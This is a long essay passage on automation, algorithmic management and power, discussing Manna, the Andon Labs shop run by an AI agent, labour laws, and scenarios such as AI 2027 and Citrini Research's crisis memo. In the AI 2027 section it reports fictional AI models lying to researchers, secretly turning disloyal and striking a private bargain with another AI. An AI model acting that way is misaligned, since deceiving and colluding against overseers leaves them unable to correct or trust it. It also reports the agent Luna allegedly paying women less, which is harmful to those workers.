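If this is true, the residents have gained far more than comfort. Nobody is rich enough to choose their candidates, no employer can dismiss them, and anyone who looks up a neighbour's movements leaves a record. But Brain never shows the residents voting or changing a rule. Renson wrote the nine core principles, including "Obey the rules", and newcomers have to sign them before they leave America. Each shareholder has one voice among as many as a billion. People also can't protest against a bad rule by breaking it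 in public, as civil rights protesters in the United States did, because a referee could stop them before they began.

Jacob asks what would stop someone from taking over the system and turning everybody into zombies. Linda answers that nobody can reprogram Vertebrane, because it learns as a mind does, never blindly runs a program, and has a stricter moral code than most people. But the same safeguard could stop a majority of residents from abolishing the referees, if the machines judged that their moral code forbade it. Brain protects the residents from a tyrant by making the machines less obedient, which brings them closer to Williamson's humanoids than to the Manna system they replaced.

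Leaving is no easier. Burt becomes one of the "Vites", about half the population, who live in virtual worlds while Vertebrane feeds, washes and exercises their bodies. Researchers are developing racks where a Vite's brain could live without a body. Burt depends on one system at least as heavily as Vashti does in "The Machine Stops".

The new ownership therefore restores people's income, and probably their purpose, but they have power only if their votes can bind the referees, which Brain asks the reader to take on trust. His alternative also does nothing for those left behind, since a person could join only by having bought a share or knowing somebody who had. The owners in the United States give up nothing, and the American robots let Jacob go because they then have one less person to feed. A society that wanted to copy the plan would have to buy its robots while ordinary people still had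 $1,000 to spare.

### Software managers in real firms

Warehouses were already using headsets to direct workers from shelf to shelf when Brain wrote *Manna*. Software has since taken over parts of management in most large economies. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The survey asked about fifteen kinds of tool, including software that sets schedules, measures working speed or tracks location, and more than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more.

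These figures overstate how close firms are to Manna. The definition includes software that only collects data on workers, and the tools need not involve AI. The figures also rely on managers' descriptions of their own firms. The more severe uses were rarer. Across all the countries, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance and 23% used it to reward good performance.

The OECD also found some support for Jacob's father. Nearly two-thirds of managers who used the tools had some concern about them, and the most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. But in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan, managers at firms without the tools gave staff resistance as the second most common reason for not using them, after cost. In the United States, the second reason was a lack of skills. Workers who object can evidently still slow the spread of such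 systems, at least in some countries.

Amazon's warehouses are the best-known parallel to Manna's task timing. Lecher (2019), in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*, described documents from a labour dispute in Baltimore. The company's system measured each worker's rate and time off task, and generated warnings and dismissals without input from a supervisor. Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at that warehouse for low productivity in a little over a year. The company said that supervisors could override the system, which made it less independent than Manna 3.0, though this made little difference to a worker whose supervisor never intervened.

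Uber's trip requests resemble Manna's calls for help. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, interviewed drivers and read their online forums. At the time, drivers had to accept a trip before they knew where the passenger was going, and they could lose access to the app if they refused too many. In theory they could work whenever they liked, just as Jacob's colleagues can in theory say no when Manna calls. But an Uber driver could switch the app off and drive for a rival, which could not see Uber's records.

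I can't point to an exact equivalent of Brain's nationwide blacklist in these cases, but hiring software can produce a similar result in a different way. *The Manager in the Machine* (Shaping Tomorrow, 2026), citing an HR Dive news report, says that Stanford researchers examined 4 million job applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor's screening algorithm. They found racial disparities and a "systemic rejection rate" of 10%, presumably meaning that the algorithm turned down about one applicant in ten everywhere they applied. The vendor's own audits had found no bias because they pooled the results.

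In Brain's story, Canis and the employers who refused him all knew the reason. But an applicant rejected by the same software at every firm has done nothing wrong at work, may never learn that a single algorithm made all the decisions, and has no period of good behaviour to complete. Laws against sharing personnel files would not prevent this, because the employers need not exchange any records.

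### The shop that Luna manages

In 2026 Andon Labs, a small San Francisco company that tests what AI systems can do in real businesses, built something much closer to Manna. It gave an AI agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude, $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna's job was to run the shop, Andon Market, with two human employees. It chose the stock, set the prices, advertised the jobs and interviewed the applicants.

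Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, say they have no plans for a chain. They believe AI managers are coming regardless, and they would rather run them first and monitor them. The restaurant chains that copied Burger-G had a similar reason for going ahead, although Andon Labs is selling knowledge about AI managers rather than food.

Some of Luna's decisions would fit into Brain's story. SUCCESS's *What an AI Boss Gets Right* (2026) reports that Luna changed the staff handbook after security camera footage showed an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour. It also reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below a man's, a serious charge that rests on this one account. Luna was also clumsier than Brain's software ever is, and failed to schedule anyone for the opening day.

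In August 2026, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it, so staff at Andon Labs had to remind Luna of the policy and ask for a review of the employee's record. Luna then recommended dismissal and people carried it out, according to *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!*, a report in the Telugu newspaper Sakshi. Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human, and claimed that "most models would have done the same". Most shopkeepers would probably have dismissed the employee too, and much sooner.

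Canis, by contrast, loses his job the third time he is late. Brain imagined management software that applied every paragraph of the manual and forgot nothing. Luna can interview a stranger and commission a mural, which Manna 1.0 could not do, but does not reliably remember its own rule. An employee may prefer a forgetful manager for a while, but nobody can be sure which rules apply under one, and the person who was late 17 times may reasonably have concluded that lateness didn't matter.

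The employee also had more protection than Canis. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and adding "For now." No network passes Luna's records to other shops. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, describes an agent that makes dozens of decisions a day alone and refers difficult ones to "the Board". Brain's restaurants have no such stage between the software and the owners.

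The shop is a demonstration, and it is weak evidence for replacing managers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a local reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Burger-G's rivals copied Manna because it saved $250 million a year. Rivals don't have that reason to copy Luna yet, though better models may change this quickly.

### What human review can fix

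Lawmakers have concentrated on dismissal. At the end of its 2026 session, the California legislature passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, by 28 votes to 10 in the Senate and 53 to 14 in the Assembly, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The bill would forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Where such a system was the main evaluator, a person would have to review and corroborate its decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). Workers could find out whether AI had played a part and ask to see the data. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) adds that employers would have to give notice when they rely mainly on such systems.

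Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025. He shared McNerney's concerns but thought the rules were too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The state's union federation, which has 2.3 million members, backed the 2026 bill that went to his desk. Workers in *Manna* have no such organisation to represent them.

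Human review would catch some mistakes. Oliver Kayas of Liverpool Business School, quoted in SUCCESS, points out that an algorithm may propose disciplining someone for missing a target when it has no information that the person has been bereaved. But human review would have done little for Canis, because a reviewer at Burger-G would have read paragraph 12.1 and approved the decision. McNerney says that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", and Manna is such a tool, controlled by Joe Garcia. The bill leaves employers free to write harsh rules, and it doesn't affect pay.

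The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024) goes further for the people it covers, who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand written reasons and a review. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. They must also tell workers' representatives about automated systems and consult them on major changes.

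Two of its other provisions are relevant to the wage argument. If a platform controls how people work, the law will presume that they are its employees unless the platform proves otherwise, which can bring them a minimum wage and paid leave. Workers also have the right to take their ratings and work data with them. Manna's employers used shared records to close off other jobs, but a courier with five years of good reviews could use the same kind of record to get a new job. This would raise the outside option in the formula if rival platforms accept one another's ratings.

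The directive would not cover Burger-G, because a restaurant chain with its own employees is not a platform. The OECD notes a debate in Europe about wider rules on algorithmic management, covering transparency, the protection of workers' data and possible bans on collecting some of it.

### What Brain got wrong

The version of *Manna* on Brain's website gives few dates. An earlier edition is full of them, and most have now passed.

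| Event in the story | Date in the earlier edition | What has happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every firm with many minimum-wage workers uses Manna or similar software | About 2014 | Most American firms use some management software, though little of it directs people step by step |
| No human airline pilots or air traffic controllers | 2015 | Airlines and control towers still employ both |
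| First breakthrough in computer vision | 2016 | Neural networks made a large advance in image recognition in 2012 |
| A cheap vision chip, followed by robots for most manual jobs | 2023 | Powerful chips for vision are on sale, and most cooks, cleaners and builders are still human |
| Large retailers replace their staff with robots | 2030 | Still in the future |
| Terrafoam | 2050 | Still in the future |

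Some of Brain's technical guesses were good. In his earlier edition, a chip company discovers that simple 8-bit arithmetic is enough for machine vision. Google was using specialised 8-bit chips to run neural networks by 2015, eight years earlier than in the story.

His larger mistake was to think that robots lacked only vision. He writes that fingers with fine motor control were easy to make and that the rest of the hardware had been ready for a decade. Engineers have since built systems that recognise objects very well, but robots still struggle to clean an unfamiliar restroom. The error matters because his step from low pay to no work depends on machines becoming able to do nearly all manual jobs within a few years of one another. A slower and more uneven change would give people more time to vote, organise and retrain.

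Brain also wrongly expected software to replace middle managers first and leave everyone else working in headsets. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said these tools had increased the need for analytical skills, and 32% said the same of social skills, so the software has mostly changed the managers' job. The survey did not cover managers who had already lost their jobs.

Marshall Brain also did not foresee machines that could write. In the story, Jacob trains as a teacher and finds a post in 2020 because education is one of the few fields that Manna has hardly touched. ChatGPT reached real classrooms in the school year that began in 2022, long before robots began cleaning them.

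## Scenario stories of 2025 and 2026: obedient AI, a few commanders and no customers

By 2025 software could write, program and answer letters, and scenario writers began to ask what would happen if it did office work well and obeyed orders. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, a committee of executives and officials commands the AI. In Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), any firm or shopper can command it for a small fee. The economy then collapses because the workers who lose their jobs to AI were most of other firms' customers.

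### A committee in charge

Kokotajlo and colleagues follow OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. In autumn 2027 its researchers find signs that the latest model, Agent-4, is working against them. In the "race" ending, the company carries on regardless. In the "slowdown" ending, its Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to stop and check. The researchers then catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build successors, beginning with one whose reasoning they can read in English. By early 2028 they have an AI that follows its written instructions, which leaves open who writes those instructions.

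The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to close the AI projects of five American rivals of OpenBrain and have them sell it most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. The rivals agree in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, and it must approve any change to the AI's instructions. Some members daydream about taking over the world but worry that their allies would betray them. Every member may read everyone else's conversations with the AI, so nobody can easily use it to plot.

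Other people lose their livelihoods in stages. The market for junior programmers is in turmoil by late 2026. Congress sends displaced workers a few pandemic-style payments, and in 2028 both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. AIs watch factory workers through cameras and tell them exactly how to install each part, much as Manna told Jane how to clean the restroom. By October 2028 AI systems in government manage the change so well that people are happy to be replaced. A year later everybody has enough. Some people do makeshift government jobs like those of Vonnegut's Reeks and Wrecks, and others live on a generous basic income and ask the AI on their phones how to plan their lives.

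The loss of power is harder to see, because elections continue. The AI could be the best campaign adviser available, so whoever is allowed to use it would probably win. The committee gives both parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because it expects that someone would otherwise tell the press. When voters ask who controls the AI, the Vice President describes the committee as a group of experts and gives no details. He wins easily. The vote is mostly fair, but only because most of the committee wanted it to be.

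Kokotajlo and colleagues doubt that this can last. Eventually the committee must either hand control to elected bodies or use the AI to end democracy, and the story ends before it does either. They argue that divisions within the committee give Congress a chance, since members who lose an argument can go public and the AI will then not be working for only one side. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario for style, is fairly gloomy about the result. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, he expects that by default a few dozen people will hold power, too divided to be "crushingly dictatorial" but still running what he calls technofeudalism.

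Dividing control of AI is a plausible and familiar safeguard, but the story weakens it early. Merging the companies puts more people on the committee and leaves nobody outside it with comparable AI. Before the merger, a rival firm could have helped Congress or an opposition candidate, but afterwards outsiders have to rely on disagreements among committee members.

Not all the AI in the story obeys. China's model is secretly disloyal and makes a private bargain with the American one. The two design another AI to enforce it, and that AI must uphold the treaty even if later ordered not to. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and they do not recommend it. They have also explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later.

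Their 2026 sequel, "AI 2040: Plan A", shows that they worry more about people losing power than losing work. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it describes the future they would prefer, in which the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040, keep the process reversible and spread the technology's power widely. Even so, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

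### Layoffs that pay for more layoffs

The essay by Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from a peak near 8,000 in October 2026. Nobody has lost control of the AI, which has exceeded expectations throughout.

The trouble begins when programming tools become good enough for a large company to threaten to build its own software. One buyer uses the threat to get a 30% discount. The software maker ServiceNow charges its customers for each user, so when they cut 15% of their staff they also cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow responds by cutting its own staff by 15% and spending the savings on AI. Companies threatened by a new technology have tended to resist it, but these are losing money too fast to do so.

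Shoppers then get obedient AI agents of their own, which compare every delivery app, cancel forgotten subscriptions, look for cheaper insurance each year and avoid the card fee of 2–3% by paying in digital currency. Commissions for buyers' estate agents fall from 2.5–3% to under 1% in big cities. Each saving comes out of the income of a firm that employed people. In the first half of *Manna*, Brain gave the machines only to employers, so he had no equivalent of this step, in which consumers help to destroy one another's jobs by saving money.

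People who lose office jobs take worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year drives for Uber and earns $45,000, and when many others do the same, pay falls for the drivers already there. Employers keep firing because AI keeps improving, and they spend much of the savings on more AI. Citrini Research says this loop has "no natural brake". In a normal slump, for example, builders stop building, then interest rates fall and building becomes worthwhile again, which helps end the slump. Nothing in this slump makes workers worth rehiring.

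The essay emphasizes that the people losing work do most of the discretionary spending. It assumes that white-collar workers hold half of American jobs and do about 75% of discretionary spending, and that the top 10% of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending. A 2% fall in white-collar employment therefore cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters. Then loans to software companies go bad, including $5 billion lent to the customer-service firm Zendesk, and the losses reach life insurers that had invested households' savings in such loans. By the date of the memo, people with excellent credit records are starting to miss mortgage payments, in a market worth $13 trillion.

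Citrini Research calls the story a scenario, not a prediction. In a separate 2026 piece on its site, the firm argued that actual hiring had been weak for nearly three years and that this was probably a return to normal after the pandemic. Investors reacted to the story anyway. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes that week's fall in share prices as possibly the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

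### Can goods lose their buyers?

Two days after the essay appeared, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). He noted that unemployment was 4.28% and that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year. His main objection is that production cannot boom while demand collapses because, as a matter of accounting, a country's output over a year equals what households, firms, government and foreign buyers spend on it.

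The objection works against "Ghost GDP", Citrini's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Firms that cannot sell their goods may stockpile them for a quarter or two, and statisticians count the stockpile as investment, but then the firms cut production. The objection is much weaker against the slump the essay describes, because total spending and total output are also equal when both have fallen. In the story, American output is shrinking by the second quarter of 2027.

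The essay describes a firm that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Suppose that its sales are $120 million a year before and after the change, that workers spend 90% of their income, and that the owners of the firm and of its AI supplier spend 40%. Suppose also that every firm in the economy is like this one. The sales figure and the spending rates are invented, and for simplicity all the money paid for AI goes to the supplier's owners.

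| $ million | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 100 | 70 |
| Paid to the AI supplier | 5 | 20 |
| Profit | 15 | 30 |
| Total income | 120 | 120 |
| Household spending out of that income | 98 | 83 |
| Spending needed from investment, government and exports | 22 | 37 |

Household spending falls by $15 million, the $30 million of lost wages times the difference between the two spending rates (0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5). Total income hasn't changed yet, but it will fall if nobody else spends the missing $15 million. If other spending stayed at $22 million and income were divided as in the second column, sales would eventually settle at about $71 million. Prices, pay and interest rates never adjust in this simple model, so the size of the fall means little.

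Several things could close the gap:

- The owners could invest an extra $15 million, for instance in data centres, which would also give builders work.
- The government could borrow the $15 million that the owners are not spending and use it to buy something, such as roads.
- It could tax the owners and pay the money to those who lost their jobs. Each dollar it moved would add only 50 cents of spending, because the owners would have spent 40 cents of it and the recipients spend 90, so it would have to replace the whole $30 million of lost wages.
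- The firm could cut its prices. If it gave up its extra $15 million of profit this way, the remaining wages of $70 million would buy what $80 million used to buy.

Each of these has a counterpart in Flight's argument. Citadel Securities points out that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers but still spend, invest and pay taxes. Flight argues that demand would fall for good only if investment opportunities dried up while governments persistently failed to redistribute, and expects democracies to act before then. The first condition is hard to reconcile with Citrini's own story, in which technology companies still put $150–200 billion a quarter into data centres during the slump. Whether governments would redistribute is a guess about politics, and Citrini guesses the opposite, describing a government that has only started to consider proposals after two years of layoffs.

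Citrini also weakens its argument by having high earners lose their jobs, because high earners save more than other people. The essay uses those savings to explain why their spending holds up for a while. If the dismissed workers had been spending 60% of their pay instead of 90%, the gap in the example would be $6 million. The gap might widen again, because in the story people who still have jobs start saving in case they are next.

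Flight argues that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing than firms use now, and that the demand would raise its price enough to slow the layoffs. If the price of AI doubled, layoffs would save the firm in the example nothing, because it would pay $110 million either way. Citrini, by contrast, assumes that AI gets cheaper every quarter. Both forces are real, and the outcome depends on how quickly the supply of chips and power stations grows compared with demand, which neither author estimates.

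Lichtenberg (2026) reported the reply in *Fortune*, but the headline, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, overstates it. Flight shows that a lasting collapse would require several things to go wrong at once, including near-total replacement of workers and no response from government. His evidence that replacement is far off, such as the steady share of people who use AI daily at work, describes early 2026, when Citrini's story has hardly begun. Bloch's companion story, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, starts from Citrini's premise that AI works very well and ends in prosperity, though Bloch grants that the gloomy version is internally consistent. The premise evidently doesn't determine what happens to demand.

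Even if Flight is completely right, the workers in the example would be badly off. If the owners invest the missing $15 million, the economy avoids a slump, but wages are still $70 million, because the investment replaces the laid-off workers' spending and not their income. Lower prices help everyone who buys the goods, but they don't make up for all the lost income. Only redistribution or new jobs would do that, and in Citrini's story AI can do most of the new jobs too.

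### Pohl's opposite problem

In Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague" (1954), robots produce so much that the government makes people consume it. Ration books set how much each family has to eat, wear and use up, and the poorest have the largest quotas. A promotion brings the right to consume less. Morey Fry, who is poor and so has to live in luxury, has married Cherry, a judge's daughter who grew up with the simple life of the rich. The strain of meeting their quota is ruining the marriage. Morey secretly sets his household robots to use the clothes and sports equipment for him. He expects punishment when the authorities find out, but they are delighted and adopt the idea everywhere.

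Pohl never gives a convincing reason why nobody switches off some of the robots. The story is a satire on an economy that treats production as good in itself. The robots make what the plan tells them to, and the planners, like the managers in *Player Piano*, do not ask whether anyone wants it.

Pohl's government has nevertheless solved the problem that destroys Citrini's economy. Citrini's dismissed managers cannot pay for the meals and holidays they want, while Morey is entitled to more goods than he can bear to use. Both authors cut the connection between doing a job and being able to buy what the economy makes, but Pohl replaces it with ration books, so his characters lose no livelihood. A gentler government could have given Morey the same entitlement without obliging him to use it. This makes Citrini's crash look more like a failure of policy than a result of the technology, though a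 government still has to choose the policy and pay for it.

Pohl's robot consumers are more disturbing than his light tone suggests. Once Morey's robots are wearing out the shoes, the factories no longer need him. He is fortunate that the Ration Board keeps providing for him, because he is no longer useful to it even as a consumer. Firms could likewise prosper by selling to one another, with few human customers, if AI companies bought enough chips, buildings and electricity. Citrini jokes that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, which implies that an economy of machines must run out of customers, but that overlooks these purchases.

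### Why would a state look after people it doesn't need?

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that a state would probably stop looking after its people if it no longer needed their work. Its essays make this case through incentives rather than a plot, though Laine also wrote a three-part scenario, *A History of the Future*, which runs to 2040. Since the Industrial Revolution, states have needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have had selfish reasons to provide schools, health care and a degree of freedom. In the essays, AI first takes people's jobs and then removes the need for ordinary people in the economy. A government that collects its revenue from a few AI companies would then have little to gain from educating its citizens or keeping them content.

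The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the theory that states living on oil or minerals can neglect their people because they don't depend on taxing them. Kokotajlo and colleagues also compare the America of 2029 to a poor country on top of giant oil fields, but they predict that its politicians will be unusually generous to people without work. Drago and Laine would presumably expect that generosity to last only as long as the politicians needed votes.

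In the argument, firms take the first step through what Drago calls pyramid replacement. They stop hiring beginners, then automate the jobs above them, working their way up. Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025), a podcast episode with Drago, lists tacit knowledge (what workers know but have never written down) as one barrier to automation. It also covers the privacy risks of AI training. The two topics are connected, as in *Player Piano*, where the engineers needed the machinist Rudy Hertz only until they had his movements on tape. Drago has a commercial interest here because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which promotes a way of building AI that protects privacy.

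The comparison with oil rests on disputed evidence. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined those data and found that oil did hold democracy back after the 1970s, when governments took over the wells from foreign companies and began to keep most of the revenue. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger depends heavily on who collects the money, and it is not yet clear who will collect the money from AI.

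Norway is an encouraging case because it already had a working democracy and tax system when it struck oil in 1969, and it later put much of the revenue into a public fund. Most of the countries leading in AI, with the major exception of China, also had elections before they developed it. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes because oil replaced very few of them, whereas advanced AI could bring the state revenue while putting most of its other taxpayers out of work.

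Voters could refuse to let their governments neglect them. Pensioners neither work nor fight, yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets, partly because pensioners vote. A pessimist can answer that democracy depends on many people being useful as workers and soldiers, and that elections would not survive long without this. The example of pensioners doesn't settle the matter, because they live among younger people who work, staff the government and expect to be old one day. No country has yet tried to remain a democracy when the state had no use for its population.

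According to an early version of the argument, the outcome would be locked in within one to five years of AI becoming better and cheaper than people at most economic activity. If the pessimist is right, voters would have to win a claim on the income from AI while they could still strike, tax and refuse, before most of them had felt any loss. Drago and Laine want developers to build technology that keeps people economically relevant or lets them own the AI systems that do the work. Ownership is close to Brain's answer in the Australian half of *Manna*. Technology that keeps people relevant is harder to picture, because a tool that makes a worker more valuable today often gives its maker the data to replace the worker later.

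## What risk analyses before 2019 said about machines under control

Drago and Laine published their warning about states and unneeded citizens seventy-three years after *Player Piano* and twenty-two years after *Manna*. Several economists, mathematicians and roboticists had already written about obedient machines, and some of them made points that novelists only made later. The criticism that analysts worried about rebellion and missed the trouble with obedient machines applies better to research on AI risk after about 2000, which increasingly defined its subject as machines that fail to do what their makers want.

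### Keynes on leisure

John Maynard Keynes (1930) wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* during a slump, but asked how people would live in a hundred years. He popularised the term "technological unemployment" for the unemployment that results when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called this "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He reckoned that if capital grew by 2% a year, the world would have seven and a half times as much equipment after a century, and he predicted a standard of living four to eight times as high.

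The end of scarcity worried Keynes more than unemployment did. He argued that people evolved to struggle for subsistence, so solving that problem would deprive mankind of "its traditional purpose". He expected something like a general "nervous breakdown", and thought it had already started among the wives of the well-to-do, who no longer had to cook, clean or mend and found nothing they liked better. Vonnegut's Wanda Hagstrohm is in the same position twenty-two years later, on a corpsman's pay. Keynes saw the idle rich as an advance guard for everyone else and thought most of them had "failed disastrously". He proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, which he thought would satisfy most people's need to do something.

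The machines in Keynes's essay are ordinary equipment, so he never asks who controls them. He lists population, peace, trust in science and the rate of saving as the things that would set the pace of progress, but not ownership of the equipment. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* objects that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. Most full-time employees in rich countries still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week Keynes predicted. He also ignores political power. But he saw that people can be comfortable and still lose something when nobody needs their work.

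### Wiener's letter to a union

In August 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union. In the letter, now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), he says that a leading industrial corporation had asked him whether to start making automatic controls. A small, cheap computer could read thermometers and photoelectric cells and use the results to move machinery, he writes, and this would lead to "the factory without employees". He knew what to advise the corporation, but refused to help because he expected disastrous unemployment if such factories were "in the hands of the present industrial set-up".

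Wiener doubted that his refusal would make much difference, because the ideas were "very much in the air" and somebody else would soon sell them to industry. He therefore suggested that the union act first by taking part in producing the machines and putting the profits into an organisation working for labour. If the union preferred to suppress the technology, he would support that instead. His plan would put the same machines under different control. The union could bargain for a share of them only while employers still needed its members.

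In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, quoted here from the revised edition of 1954), Wiener argues that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He thought the slump might ruin even the industries that had adopted the machines, but an industrialist could take a quick profit and get out first. Citrini Research's memo describes a longer version of this loop, and neither version requires malice.

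Wiener expected a crisis within ten to twenty years, or two if war came, but his timing was wrong. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a later post on his forecast, says that more than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs to automation in a first wave beginning in the 1960s. It adds that automation does not seem to have raised unemployment nearly as much across the whole economy. The planning with labour that Wiener wanted never happened. In the preface to *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he still called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural".

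Wiener also worried about machines in government. A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had reviewed his earlier book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would collect data on markets and opinion and work out the best political move. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game. It could offer everyone else a choice between "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation" and win without violence. Asimov's Machines deal with their opponents in much the same way.

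Wiener answered that the machine was far too crude to take over by itself. He thought the danger was that a person or group would use the obedient machine to tighten their hold on everybody else. He applied the same thought to organisations, writing that when a firm or an army uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it hardly matters that the parts are flesh and blood. Jacob's father makes the same complaint in *Manna* when he sees his son in a headset.

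The book therefore covers both lost wages and lost power, but in successive, barely connected chapters. Wiener treats the unemployed as people without money and does not ask whether a government would still have to listen to them, although he had just written to a man whose influence came from being able to stop the car factories.

### Good's docile machine

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, took the end of work almost for granted. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" of improvement. Machines would then handle all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. Whether this led to Utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled it. The important thing, he wrote, was "to give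 them the aim of serving human beings".

Good (1966) gave the best-known form of the argument, that the first machine to surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. A writer in Gizmodo notes that people who quote the passage usually leave out the condition about docility. They also leave out the paper's first sentence, in which Good claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

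Good's condition covers the machine but not the people giving it orders. Manna and the lathes in Ilium are all docile. The word "us" in his sentence is harmless if the alternative is extermination, because everybody would lose. But if the machine obeys, "us" leaves unclear who instructs it, and people might reasonably want to know whether they are included. His earlier paper has the same gap, since the machines are to serve "human beings" and nobody has to choose between one human being and another.

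*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI, places Good's 1959 remark after Turing's 1951 statement that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Later researchers took up this line of thought but left out Good's millions of unemployed people.

### Moravec's pensioners

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described life with obedient robots in far more detail. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he forecast four generations of general-purpose robots, starting with "literal-minded slaves" in the first decade of this century and reaching human-level reasoning in the 2030s. He expected them to displace so many workers that shorter hours could not keep everyone employed.

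Service jobs would not replace the lost work for long. Barbers and entertainers can earn a living because people who work on farms and in factories buy from them. As robots replace those customers, money collects in the automated industries and stops returning to service workers, because robots don't buy services. At the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford. Citrini Research described a very similar economy thirty-three years later.

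Moravec saw that owners would go on collecting dividends and spending them, which is part of the answer Citadel Securities later gave to Citrini. He compared the result to feudal times, when craftsmen lived by selling to the gentry. He did not think this arrangement would last, because a majority with time, communications and the vote "would vote to change the system". He mentions an early 1980s proposal by James Albus, an automation expert at the National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Brain's Australia Project, about twenty years later, has much the same design. Moravec himself proposed taxing robot companies, paying the money out through social security and gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth".

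He had little patience with worries about purpose. He argued that people's tribal past had prepared them for idleness, because hunter-gatherers could live on an afternoon's fishing or berry-picking and spend the rest of their time with children and friends. His examples of contented people with little need to work include the citizens of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign workers do the jobs that robots would do in his plan. These examples fit awkwardly with a plan that relies on voting. Saudis and Emiratis cannot vote out their rulers, so two of his three cases suggest that people can enjoy a generous income for as long as someone else chooses to pay it.

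In his scheme, robots would never be able to vote, and he calls the vote "one of the very few advantages humans retain". The main political task of the century would be making the robot companies keep paying pensions. Voters could fine or dissolve a disobedient company, hire other companies to use force against it, or write all of corporate law into its software, along the lines of Asimov's Three Laws.

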